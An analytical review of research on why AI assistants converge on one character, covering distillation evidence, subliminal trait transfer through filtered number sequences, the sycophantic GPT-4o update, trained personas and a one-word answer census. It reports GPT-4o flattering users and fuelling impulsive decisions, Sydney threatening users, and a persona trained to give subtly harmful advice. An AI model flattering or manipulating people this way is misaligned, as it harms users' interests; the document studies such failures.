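In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that complete tasks by using software tools. They tried to separate the steps a task requires from the steps that are optional. To cancel a flight, every agent has to use the cancellation tool, but some also look up the reservation first, which isn't necessary. If two models keep taking the same optional steps, that is better evidence of a common influence than both cancelling the flight.

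The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing customer-service tasks, then compared the trained model with Claude and with DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training. Their score for action similarity combines agreement on optional tools, habits such as checking the result after making a change, and how a model reuses one tool's output in another. They also used a general measure that compares the overall shape of the action sequences.

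| Measure | Compared with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action similarity | Claude (teacher) | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Action similarity | DeepSeek R1 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| General similarity | Claude (teacher) | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| General similarity | DeepSeek R1 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

On the action measure, the student moved towards its teacher and away from R1. It had been closer to R1 before training, but 200 examples were enough to make it closer to its teacher. On the general measure, it became more like both models by almost the same amount, probably because it had become better at the tasks and good agents work in similar ways.

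The general measure did not distinguish copying from improvement, so in other studies too, assistants that become more similar on a broad score may have copied one another, or they may all have improved.

The experiment had only one student and one teacher, and the training records came from one of the benchmarks used to measure similarity. It shows that a small amount of data can transfer a teacher's working habits within one kind of task, but it did not test whether 200 examples would also change how a model comforts a grieving user.

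Yang and colleagues then looked for signs of the same process in released models. Among 16 models from companies other than Anthropic, the reasoning version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2 was closest to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an action similarity of 82.7 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 83.0 per cent and GPT-5 scored 76.1. In conversation, Kimi-K2 and Claude both responded to progress with "Excellent!" or "Perfect!", while GPT-5 was brief and procedural. The researchers believe Kimi-K2 inherited these habits from Claude.

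This is suggestive, but the case has several weaknesses. Without extended reasoning, Kimi-K2 scored 77.9 per cent, lower than GPT-4.1. The researchers also say that the pattern in optional tools held whether or not the models succeeded, but on tasks that both models in a pair got wrong, Kimi-K2's choices were slightly closer to GPT-5's (0.387) than to Claude's (0.355). And to show that models from the same company are usually more alike than models from different companies, they compared two same-company pairs with only one cross-company pair.

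Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test their measures on released models with a confirmed history of distillation, because those models performed too poorly on the tasks. Similar habits could also come from similar guidelines or rewards. Their results are a good reason to ask Moonshot how it trained Kimi-K2, but they aren't enough to determine how it did.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

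A model trained on another model's output can sometimes acquire that model's traits, even when the text is unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud, Le and others instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything but numbers from the output, then trained a copy of the original model on it. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. They called the effect subliminal learning.

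They found that it generally required the teacher and student to share a starting model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start with parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher's parameters then change by a small amount $\Delta$. For any given input, the teacher's output changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how sensitive the output is to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its parameters change by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

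$$\Delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves the student against the teacher's change, and in general moves it at least slightly the same way. If $\Delta$ includes a love of owls, the student will tend to acquire some of that too.

The argument fails if the student started out as a different model from the teacher. It would then have its own sensitivities in place of $J$, and its parameters wouldn't correspond to the teacher's. A training step that made it better at imitating the numbers would have no particular connection with owls.

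Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain why Claude, GPT and Gemini are alike, because their developers build their own base models. It could matter when several developers build on the same open model, such as Llama or Qwen, or when a company trains a new assistant on the outputs of an older one that shares its base. In other cases, the student model has to learn the character from the visible content of the teacher's answers. This hardly limits data copying, because that content includes the headings, politeness and caution.

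### What copying explains badly

Data copying can't explain the first assistants. Before ChatGPT existed, janus was already getting the answer from text-davinci-002 that each individual must decide whether bugs are real, so the model can't have learned this from ChatGPT's transcripts. Recipe copying is a better explanation, because OpenAI had adopted a description of the assistant by then. But it doesn't explain why that description produced such an even-handed character.

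Data copying also does not easily explain the closest match between developers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were the two most similar models in Krishna and colleagues' trait test, but an earlier Claude model showed some of the weakest signs of distillation in Lee and colleagues' tests. Anthropic's methods may have changed between that model and Haiku 4.5, but on this evidence, shared aims and staff explain the match better than training on each other's answers.

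Data copying should also transfer small habits at least as readily as broad traits, since a student model learns to reproduce its teacher's words. Qiu and colleagues instead found that assistants were fairly similar in emotional tone, but each had its own stock openings and closings, which had become more different since 2024. Developers may have edited out the borrowed phrases, or later training may have replaced them. The simpler explanation is that most developers pursued similar aims with different data, either because they copied the aims or because raters everywhere rewarded similar things.

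The hardest question for both kinds of copying is why developers kept copying this character when others were available. Character.AI let people talk to George Washington or Darth Vader. Early in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes spoke as Sydney, an emotional and headstrong persona that became famous within days. One commenter on *the void* credits Sydney with empathy, heroism and a willingness to point out mistakes instead of flattering people. Sydney's transcripts were all over the web, but no major developer modeled its main assistant on Sydney.

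A defender of the copying explanation can reply that developers had reason enough to copy ChatGPT because it was commercially successful and easy to copy. ChatGPT was enormously popular, whereas Sydney embarrassed Microsoft by declaring its love for a journalist and threatening other users. A new developer with limited time would naturally imitate the product that worked. It didn't have to know which parts of ChatGPT had made it successful, and changing any of them would have been risky. *Generative AI mode collapse* adds that the drawbacks of this manner are easy to miss, because each answer looks polished on its own and the sameness is obvious only to someone who reads hundreds of them.

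This reply explains a good deal, but it still leaves room for a kind of selection. Users may have selected the character by choosing ChatGPT for its manner, which other developers then copied. Or people may have liked ChatGPT because it was free, capable and easy to use, in which case its manner may have spread only because it came with the product. OpenAI didn't launch an equally capable chatbot with a different personality alongside it, so we can't tell from ChatGPT's early success which of these happened.

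The character's survival since then is slightly better evidence, because large developers now have their own users and can try out changes in manner. But suppose a developer would replace its assistant's character only if a new one's average rating were at least 0.3 points higher, because a smaller gain wouldn't justify the cost and risk. The copied character would then survive even if the developer tried a warm tutor or a witty expert that rated 0.2 points higher.

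## Does a different reward produce a different character?

If the strong form of the selection explanation is right, any reward for rated helpfulness and harmlessness should produce the same assistant character. We can test this whether or not developers copied that character. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the rewards for GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and that single update noticeably changed how the model treated people.

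### A reward for the thumbs-up

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April made the model flatter its users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

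The solution to the RLHF objective shows how a modest change in weighting could have a large effect. Suppose a candid persona scores 0.3 points higher than a flattering one on the main reward, but 0.5 points lower on user feedback. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1 - w$, the candid persona's lead is

$$0.3(1 - w) - 0.5w = 0.3 - 0.8w$$

The candid persona's reward is 0.06 points higher than the other's at $w = 0.3$ and 0.06 points lower at $w = 0.45$. If the two personas start out equally likely and β is 0.01, the candid one would give 99.8 per cent of responses at $w = 0.3$ and 0.2 per cent at $w = 0.45$.

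Before the new version's release, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and it did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is a problem for the strong form, because giving more weight to users' approval made the model less careful. A defender could reply that a thumbs-up measures whether someone enjoyed an answer, not whether it helped them. That distinction is fair, but it limits the explanation to ratings that a developer decides to trust, and in this case OpenAI trusted its judgement over its users' ratings.

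This one incident is limited evidence. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and called its diagnosis an early assessment. Nobody outside the company could repeat the training without the new signal. The flattering version may also have remained orderly and polite in most other respects.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5.1

We have better measurements of the difference between GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5.1. Krishna and colleagues gave both models their trait test, and the two rankings of 144 traits correlated at 0.831. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update long before, so the comparison concerns GPT-4o's more usual character.

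| Trait | Rank in GPT-4o | Rank in GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 9 | 1 |
| Patient | 79 | 17 |
| Poetic | 29 | 124 |
| Mystical | 111 | 136 |

"Conservative" also rose 61 places, while "idealistic" fell 62, "nostalgic" 52 and "enthusiastic" 47.

A correlation of 0.831 sounds high, but it allows for a good deal of movement. If $d$ is the number of places a trait moves and $n$ is the number of traits, the rank correlation is

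$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

A correlation of 0.831 across 144 traits means the typical trait moved about 24 places (root mean square). The average correlation between different developers' models, 0.763, corresponds to about 29 places, and unrelated rankings would give about 59. OpenAI therefore changed its own assistant's priorities almost as much as one company's assistant typically differs from another's. Some of this movement is noise, but noise is very unlikely to explain why "poetic" moved 95 places.

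The two models probably also share a base model. Krishna and colleagues call this highly likely. If so, most of the difference between the models comes from later training, and OpenAI trained two assistants to be helpful from the same starting point but got one that is fairly poetic and one that is decidedly not. That would contradict the strong form of the single-persona claim, unless its defenders exclude poetry, nostalgia and enthusiasm from the shared character.

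The same figures support a second reading, in which both models stayed within one narrow range. "Structured" was in the top ten for both. GPT-5.1 also moved closer to other companies' assistants, since its ranking had a correlation of 0.906 with Claude Haiku 4.5's. Someone who believes training selects a single persona could argue that GPT-4o had not yet reached the shared character and that further training brought GPT-5.1 closer to it.

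This would be more convincing if users had clearly preferred the result. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored the old model for paying users within about a day, according to Lambert. OpenAI later said that some of these users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, and that their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5.1 had the lowest average score for creative traits of the nine models in Krishna and colleagues' main comparison.

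The protesters may have been a small minority. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that, by OpenAI's count, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day shortly before its retirement in February 2026. But this isn't a fair comparison of the two characters' popularity, because OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying users, who could also choose newer, more capable models.

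The two readings are hard to choose between because OpenAI hasn't published the rewards it used for either model. OpenAI was trying to reduce flattery, and Krishna and colleagues cite the company's own figures showing that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. GPT-5.1's reserve could be a side effect of that effort, a deliberate choice or a response to ratings. The comparison does show that a developer can change an assistant's character considerably and users would still recognise it as an AI assistant.

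### A personality that leaked

OpenAI has also trained one model to have several personalities. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI used a separate reward to encourage its playful style. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins.

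OpenAI applied the reward only when the instructions for the Nerdy personality were present. But as training went on, mentions of these creatures grew by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without those instructions. The company then reused some of the model's responses as supervised fine-tuning data, which probably helped the mentions spread. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

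The mathematics of reward doesn't determine how far a manner rewarded on one kind of prompt spreads to others. In this case, it spread only partly. By OpenAI's figures, a Nerdy response was still about 78 times as likely to mention a goblin as any other response. A single reward had therefore given the model a distinct second manner and left traces of it in the default character. A verbal habit is much smaller than a persona, so we can't assume that patience or humour would spread in the same way.

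### Training a character on purpose

Maiya and colleagues tested whether small open models could acquire characters very different from the usual assistant's. They chose 11 characters, including sarcastic, remorseful, impulsive, poetic and mathematical ones, as well as a malicious one that gives subtly harmful advice. They then trained the Llama, Qwen and Gemma assistants from their trait comparison to adopt each character.

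For each persona, the researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution, for example, includes a willingness to tease gently. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answered a set of prompts in character, and the model in training answered the same prompts in its ordinary manner. The researchers trained the model with DPO, using the in-character answers as preferred and the ordinary ones as rejected.

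In the last stage, the model generated 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. SFT on this data added details to the character that the constitution hadn't specified. For example, a relaxed version of Llama expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

To test whether the characters were more than an act, the researchers told the models to stop role-playing and respond naturally. A separate classifier predicted which of the 11 personas had written each response. Models that had only been told to play a character often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models kept their characters more reliably than those models did and, on average, more reliably than models whose internal activity the researchers had steered.

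In a harder test, the original model answered a question in its usual manner, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in the second response, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and self-written data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

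The constitutions described only the behaviour the researchers wanted, but training also suppressed the opposite traits. This supports the idea that training can strengthen a persona as a unit, not just a list of separate habits.

Maiya and colleagues' results on general ability are mixed, although they say character training had little or no effect on it except with the malicious persona. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 per cent to 47.4 with a loving persona and 47.9 with one devoted to human flourishing. But its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose from about 60 per cent to 70. With the flourishing persona, Llama lost between 1.1 and 3.3 points on all five tests. The researchers ran these tests on only three of the 11 personas, so we don't know how the sarcastic or impulsive ones would have scored.

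These changes are small, which suggests that competence doesn't require the orderly manner. The method also needed few resources, since it trained small add-ons to existing models and didn't use human ratings. This makes it harder to argue that developers keep the usual character because they can't produce another.

This has less bearing on the premise that typicality breaks ties between personas. Maiya and colleagues left no tie to break, because the in-character answer always won. Even if it had won only 99 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model would give it a reward lead of 4.6 points. At β = 0.1, the setting they used, the ideal trained model would multiply the persona's odds by $e^{46}$, or about $10^{20}$, which is more than any plausible preference for typical text could offset.

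Typicality bias can therefore decide an assistant's character only if the developer doesn't specify a character and train for it. Most large developers now have detailed views about how their assistants should behave, so the bias may explain more about early assistants than about recent ones.

We also don't know whether people would rate these characters highly, because Maiya and colleagues didn't ask people which persona was more helpful. They used a language model to judge the coherence of responses, and it usually found the trained models more coherent than those that had only received instructions. A sarcastic assistant that earned high helpfulness ratings would refute the strong form, but this experiment rewarded sarcasm for matching a description.

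### Playing a thousand people

If training can produce such different characters, a finished assistant might also be able to play many characters on request. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested whether eight models could imitate a varied population. They wrote 1,144 profiles from 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Each model answered a 44-question personality test as each of these people, and the researchers compared its answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

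They measured coverage by drawing a boundary around each real person's answers that reached that person's near neighbours, and then counting the share of these neighbourhoods that contained at least one simulated person. They also estimated the number of independent ways in which answers varied. Finally, if $p_c$ is the share of answers that use option $c$, they calculated the effective number of options as

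$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 5 if all five options are equally common.

| Population | Coverage | Dimensions of variation | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 3.36 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

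CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on literary characters. That training seems to have made it worse at mimicking a population, since it chose the middle option 83.7 per cent of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, gave very varied answers, but few resembled any real person's. Adding more profiles didn't make any model's answers match the real population's.

However, the simulated people didn't all turn into the same polite assistant. The models that most faithfully followed their instructions exaggerated the differences between personality types. Psychologists often measure the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and a gap of 2 is huge. For Qwen3-32B, the average gap between simulated people with high and low levels of a trait was 13.7 standard deviations. Its extraverts were all very extraverted, in much the same way.

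Some of this clustering may come from the profiles themselves, which set each of five personality traits to one of three levels. This allows only 243 combinations, whereas real people vary continuously. A model that followed the profiles literally would produce clusters even if it could imitate subtler differences.

The moral questions come closer to showing a default character behind the roles. A profile's political views explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model's answers to 131 ethical dilemmas. In one example, the answers of Qwen3-32B's most conservative and most liberal personas both clustered on the neutral option. But CoSER-Llama-8B, the narrowest model on the personality test, used the widest range of answers on the dilemmas, so the narrowing depends heavily on the task.

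The researchers describe post-training as a plausible but unproven cause. They tested no base models, which are poor at following instructions to play a role, and none of the main assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They found that post-trained models tend to reduce people to types, which is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a survey but is weak evidence that helpfulness ratings select a single persona.

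### The same reassurance for everyone

The evidence about personal advice is more relevant to the question because the models answered as themselves. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 1,280 situations described on Reddit and sorted the replies into five approaches. "Technician" replies were neutral and practical, and the table shows the other four approaches.

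| | Helps people make their own realistic decisions | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Comforts | Healer | Enabler |
| Challenges | Stoic | Doomer |

Between 91.3 and 99.8 per cent of the models' replies were Healer replies, compared with 46.2 per cent of the replies that people had written. If $p_i$ is the share of replies that take approach $i$, the effective number of approaches is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

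The figure was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the three models. A language model sorted the replies. With other models as judges, the size of the gap changed, but the figure for people was still higher.

The human replies came from many people, so their variety isn't a fair standard for a single adviser. One kind person might comfort nearly everyone who asked for help. But the agreement between three companies' models supports the narrow-range reading of the GPT comparison. Users found OpenAI's newer models colder than GPT-4o, yet GPT-5.1 still reassured almost everybody.

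Kumar and colleagues examined Olmo 3 7B after each stage of training to see where this habit came from. Healer replies made up 26.9 per cent of the base model's advice, 70.2 per cent after SFT, 78.2 per cent after DPO and 74.0 per cent in the finished assistant. Most of the increase therefore came before any preference training, as in some earlier studies of diversity.

The researchers then tried to make the finished Olmo assistant more flexible. Training it to imitate human replies restored the variety, but much of the new advice was cynical or enabling. In a blind test, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the retrained versions above the original assistant for immediate preference only 23 to 25 per cent of the time. They may have been rejecting bad advice rather than a different character, because they also judged the retrained versions' replies less truthful and more harmful.

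A better method took the approach from human replies but kept the assistant's own wording. The assistant wrote several replies to each situation, and supervised fine-tuning used the one whose approach best matched a human reply. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the quality of the assistant's advice, as judged by another language model. The resulting assistant challenged people in 51 per cent of the situations that called for it.

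In a second blind test, 159 people ranked the new assistant above the original 49.5 per cent of the time when asked which reply the advice seeker would want immediately, and 56.3 per cent of the time when asked which would help more in the longer term. They also rated its replies as slightly more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale.

Both questions ask people to rate helpfulness, but they could lead to different characters once training amplifies the answers. Suppose both approaches start equally likely and β is 0.1. Under the RLHF formula, the new approach would make up about 45 per cent of responses if training rewarded immediate preference, and about 93 per cent if it rewarded expected longer-term help. The second figure is uncertain, and would be 72 per cent at the lower end of the margin of error.

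People had no clear immediate preference between a reassuring adviser and one who challenged them more often. This is close to the kind of tie that typicality bias is supposed to break, so if a developer rewarded only immediate preference, a slight bias towards the familiar could decide the outcome.

Kumar and colleagues' experiments also bear on whether reward pulls different models towards one character. They applied the same quality reward to two models that had learned from the same human-guided replies, one through SFT and one through DPO. The SFT model's rate of warranted challenges rose from 39.5 to 51.0 per cent, and the DPO model's rose from 21.4 to 33.0 per cent. The gap between them stayed at 18 points, whereas a shared pull towards one character should have narrowed it.

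The exact solution to the RLHF objective predicts something like this, because it multiplies a model's starting probabilities instead of erasing them. The reward raised the odds of a warranted challenge by a factor of 1.6 for the first model and 1.8 for the second. These figures come from model judges and short, single replies, and longer training might have closed the gap. But with the amount of training the researchers tried, the starting model mattered as much as the reward.

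In April 2026, nostalgebraist observed that newer assistants seemed less uniform and less coherent than older ones. This is one reader's impression, not a measurement. It doesn't contradict the results on advice, because Kumar and colleagues didn't compare older assistants with newer ones, and assistants could reassure everyone while becoming more erratic in other ways.

If the impression is accurate, the two changes may have the same cause. Developers now combine rewards for many purposes, and each can leave its own habits behind, as the Nerdy personality did. An assistant trained this way would seem less like one person, and its mixture of habits would differ from those of other companies' models. More optimisation would then be making the assistant's persona less settled, the opposite of what the selection explanation predicts.

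## What observations would separate selection from copying?

All four explanations predict that assistants will be alike, so to tell which is right, we need observations for which their predictions differ. The table below lists what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the similarity.

| Observation | Selection | Recipe copying | Data copying | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful traits shared across developers | Many | Many | Many | Many |
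| Arbitrary quirks shared across developers | Few, unless raters prefer typical text | Few, beyond what shared guidelines ask for | Many, including other assistants' oddities | Many, if the same text favours them |
| Models trained without any assistant text | Usual character appears once people rate responses | Appears only with the usual guidelines | Doesn't appear | Appears even without ratings |
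| A different population of raters | Little change | Little change under the same guidelines | Little change | Little change |
| A smaller β | Developers' models become more alike | More alike if their guidelines match | Less alike, as ratings override copied habits | Less alike, as ratings override inherited habits |
| Before and after ChatGPT's release | Likeness depends on how hard developers optimise | Likeness grows as published methods spread | Likeness jumps afterwards | No jump |

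The row on raters is less helpful than it looks, because all four explanations fit a character that stays the same when the raters change. A changed character would be more informative. If training with raters from another population produced a playful assistant, it would clearly show that reward can shape character, but it would also contradict the premise that raters everywhere favour the same things.

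Many raters today have used ChatGPT. Those who have come to expect headings may rate an answer lower without them, and training on those ratings would then pass on an earlier assistant's style even if the developer copied nothing. A good test therefore needs raters who have rarely or never used an AI assistant.

Varying β should be more revealing. Suppose two developers' models both start out as an orderly expert 90 per cent of the time and a warm tutor 10 per cent. The first developer's raters score the expert 0.1 points higher, and the second's score the tutor 0.1 points higher. At β = 1, the trained models would be the expert 91 and 89 per cent of the time, so they would look alike. At β = 0.02, the first would be the expert over 99 per cent of the time and the second 6 per cent. If two assistants become less alike as β shrinks, their likeness came from their starting models. If they become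 more alike, their raters probably favour the same things. Researchers could try this with two open models and two separately recruited groups of raters.

### Shared quirks as evidence

If assistants share arbitrary traits, that is evidence against each having been selected independently for usefulness. Shared useful traits don't separate selection from copying, because they fit every explanation. Mapmakers have sometimes used the same reasoning to catch rivals who copy their maps, by drawing a street that doesn't exist. A rival whose map shows the invented street probably copied it, whereas any surveyor could have found a real one.

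This test works only if the choice has many alternatives and doesn't affect how helpful a response is. It also shouldn't be the choice most people would make anyway.

These conditions are hard to meet. In the forum thread *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, a user asked OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a funny joke. All three gave the same one, that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. Asked for their top fact about the ocean, all three answered that it produces about half the world's oxygen.

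The ocean fact isn't arbitrary, because Claude and Gemini listed several facts in their reasoning and favoured this one for its importance, which a rater might value too. The joke is a better candidate for an arbitrary choice, but it is also short, clean and familiar. One contributor in the thread suggested that somebody had published a conversation containing the joke and that later models had learned from it. Another asked whether raters everywhere might laugh at the same safe jokes. Nobody in the thread tested either idea, and the joke alone isn't enough to decide between them.

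### One word from 105 models

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, ran a much larger test, asking 105 models from more than 20 developers for one-word answers to 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree". Each model usually answered each request eight times. Because the answers were single words, Parikh could count exact matches instead of using a similarity score or a judge.

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. Even for "Pick a word", which allows almost any answer, 372 of 816 answers (46 per cent) were "serendipity". The next most common answer was "apple", with 44. "Serendipity" was more common among models from the major developers (49 per cent) than among the rest (28 per cent), so the choice wasn't peculiar to small or unusual models.

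Many of the other matches are weaker evidence because people also have favourites. Oak made up 95 per cent of the models' trees, but 31 per cent of people in an earlier psychological study also named it first. Categories where models agree with one another but not with people are more informative. When Parikh gave each model one vote, the models' favourite matched people's in only 5 of 14 categories. When asked for fruits, 14 per cent of people named an orange first, compared with 3 of 828 model answers. However, the people were mostly American students around 2004, which may explain some of the difference.

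The models weren't just choosing common words. When Parikh ranked the 122 words they gave by frequency in ordinary text, "serendipity" came 113th. But overall frequency may be the wrong measure, because people may often mention "serendipity" when writing about their favourite words, and a request to pick a word resembles that context.

Some of the agreement also depends on whether a model uses extended reasoning before it answers. Parikh tested 25 models that can answer with or without extended reasoning, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it. A model that works through several options may tend to settle on the safest, as with the ocean fact.

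### How much does a match tell us?

Suppose one developer's model favours "serendipity", and we want to know what we learn when a second developer's model does too. Let $q$ be the probability that the second model would favour the word without any common influence. Let $c$ be the probability that a common source passes the first model's favourite on to it. The match is more likely under a common source than under independence by a factor of

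$$\frac{c + (1-c)q}{q}$$

If raters don't care which word a model picks, and the 122 words are equally likely to win, then $q$ is 1/122. With $c$ at 0.5, the probability of a match is 50.4 per cent under a common source and 0.8 per cent under independence, a ratio of about 61. If we had thought the two equally likely beforehand, we should now be about 98 per cent confident in a common source.

For oak, we can set $q$ at 0.31, the share of people who named it first, which gives a ratio of only 2.1. An arbitrary word is therefore much better evidence than an obvious tree like oak.

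But a common source could be another assistant's answers or ordinary pretraining text. The table below uses the same $c$ for both, because we can't tell from the match alone which is more likely to pass on a favourite word.

| Explanation | Probability of a match |
|---|---|
| Independent selection by usefulness alone | 0.8% |
| The second model learned from the first one's answers | 50.4% |
| Both models learned from the same pretraining text | 50.4% |

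The last two probabilities are equal, so the match is not evidence for either of those two explanations over the other. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether writers already favoured the word before assistants existed.

Typicality bias could also produce the match without either developer copying the other, although both models would still have inherited their preference from pretraining. With Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the bias's strength (α = 0.57), β = 0.1 and an assumed three tokens per word, the exponent γ that sharpens the starting probabilities is about 2.9. If "serendipity" starts at 5 per cent in both developers' models and the other 121 words share the rest equally, it rises to 64 per cent in both.

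The census therefore counts against a version of the selection explanation in which only usefulness matters, but not against one in which raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful responses.

### Tracing the word through training

Parikh tested Olmo 3.1 32B after each stage of training to find where the answer "serendipity" came from. The base model never gave the word in 199 answers. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14 per cent, but its share fell to 7 per cent after DPO and 2 per cent after reinforcement learning.

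Typicality bias does not easily explain this, because preference training made the word less common. The base model's count of zero also suggests a starting probability of at most about 1.5 per cent. With that figure, the calculation above gives a final share of only about 5 per cent, far below the 46 per cent in the census.

The SFT data are another possible source. "Serendipity" appears in 395 of 2.15 million examples. Some are synthetic records of a model using software tools, in which a random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. One language model's preference for the word could have passed to another this way. A few repetitions can be enough, as Fortier and colleagues found with an implausible metaphor, though theirs made up a much larger share of the data.

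Parikh claims only that the trace is a correlation. The trace also explains only part of the puzzle, because the finished Olmo model hardly ever picks the word.

For most other categories, the preference seems to predate SFT. Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to the leading answers in each category, usually about six. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. This supports common inheritance. It doesn't separate pretraining from data copying, because recent web text includes assistants' answers.

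Comparing assistants from before and after ChatGPT's release would help, but the companies have withdrawn many of the early models. The GPT models in the census start with GPT-3.5, the generation ChatGPT launched with. Among later releases, Parikh found that answers became more conventional in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, but less conventional in some recent Claude models. Across six major developers, the correlation between release order and unconventional answers was −0.27. It weakened to −0.12, which is indistinguishable from chance, when he compared models only within the same size class. The census therefore shows no clear general trend even after the release.

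### Models are not independent witnesses

Two versions of Claude may share a base model, training data and staff, so the second version's answer adds little evidence about whether separate developers reach the same result. Multiplying the ratio of 61 by itself for every further model that picks "serendipity" would treat these answers as independent. With 105 models, this would produce near-certainty from almost any pattern.

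If $n$ models fall into families of $m$ members each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between relatives' answers, the number of independent models they are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For example, 105 models in 21 families of five would count as 35 independent models at $\rho = 0.5$, and as only 21 if models in the same family always gave the same answer. We can make a similar correction by giving each family equal total weight, or by picking one model from each family at random and repeating the analysis many times.

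Parikh ran checks of this kind and found that they barely changed which models were most and least conventional. When he left out each model's relatives, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.993 with the original. But these checks only test the ranking of models. They don't show how many separate families favour "serendipity", the figure we need for the likelihood calculation.

A company's name isn't always a reliable guide to a model's family either. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for random numbers, favourite colours and similar one-word answers in four languages. The model with the most similar answers belonged to the same documented family 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance. The answers from Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own model, matched those from a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 about as closely as the two halves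 of a typical model's answers match each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical match and doesn't accuse the vendor of anything. Both models are in Parikh's census, where they count as the work of two companies.

Post-training can also hide a model's origin. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models is built on Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. Traces of that origin often survive smaller changes. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could still detect them in distilled models and in light adaptations of a single base model.

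We should use documented lineage to decide which models count as related. If we instead removed every model whose answers resemble another's, we would remove the resemblance we want to explain. A suspicious match such as Palmyra's should only prompt a closer look at how the developer built the model.

Models from the same family can also show what inherited answers look like. Parikh found that such models shared particular rare answers more often than their general tendencies would predict. If a model from another company shared the same rare answers, data copying would be more likely. But when he tested all 5,460 pairs of models, no single pair stood out, probably because 96 categories are too few. A longer list of requests could make this a practical test of copying between specific companies.

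DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same pretraining run, yet their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Pretraining didn't determine which answers these models gave most often, though it may supply the options.

### A decisive experiment

Observing released models cannot separate these causes, but an experiment could. Researchers would start with base models whose pretraining text all predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022, then train four versions of each.

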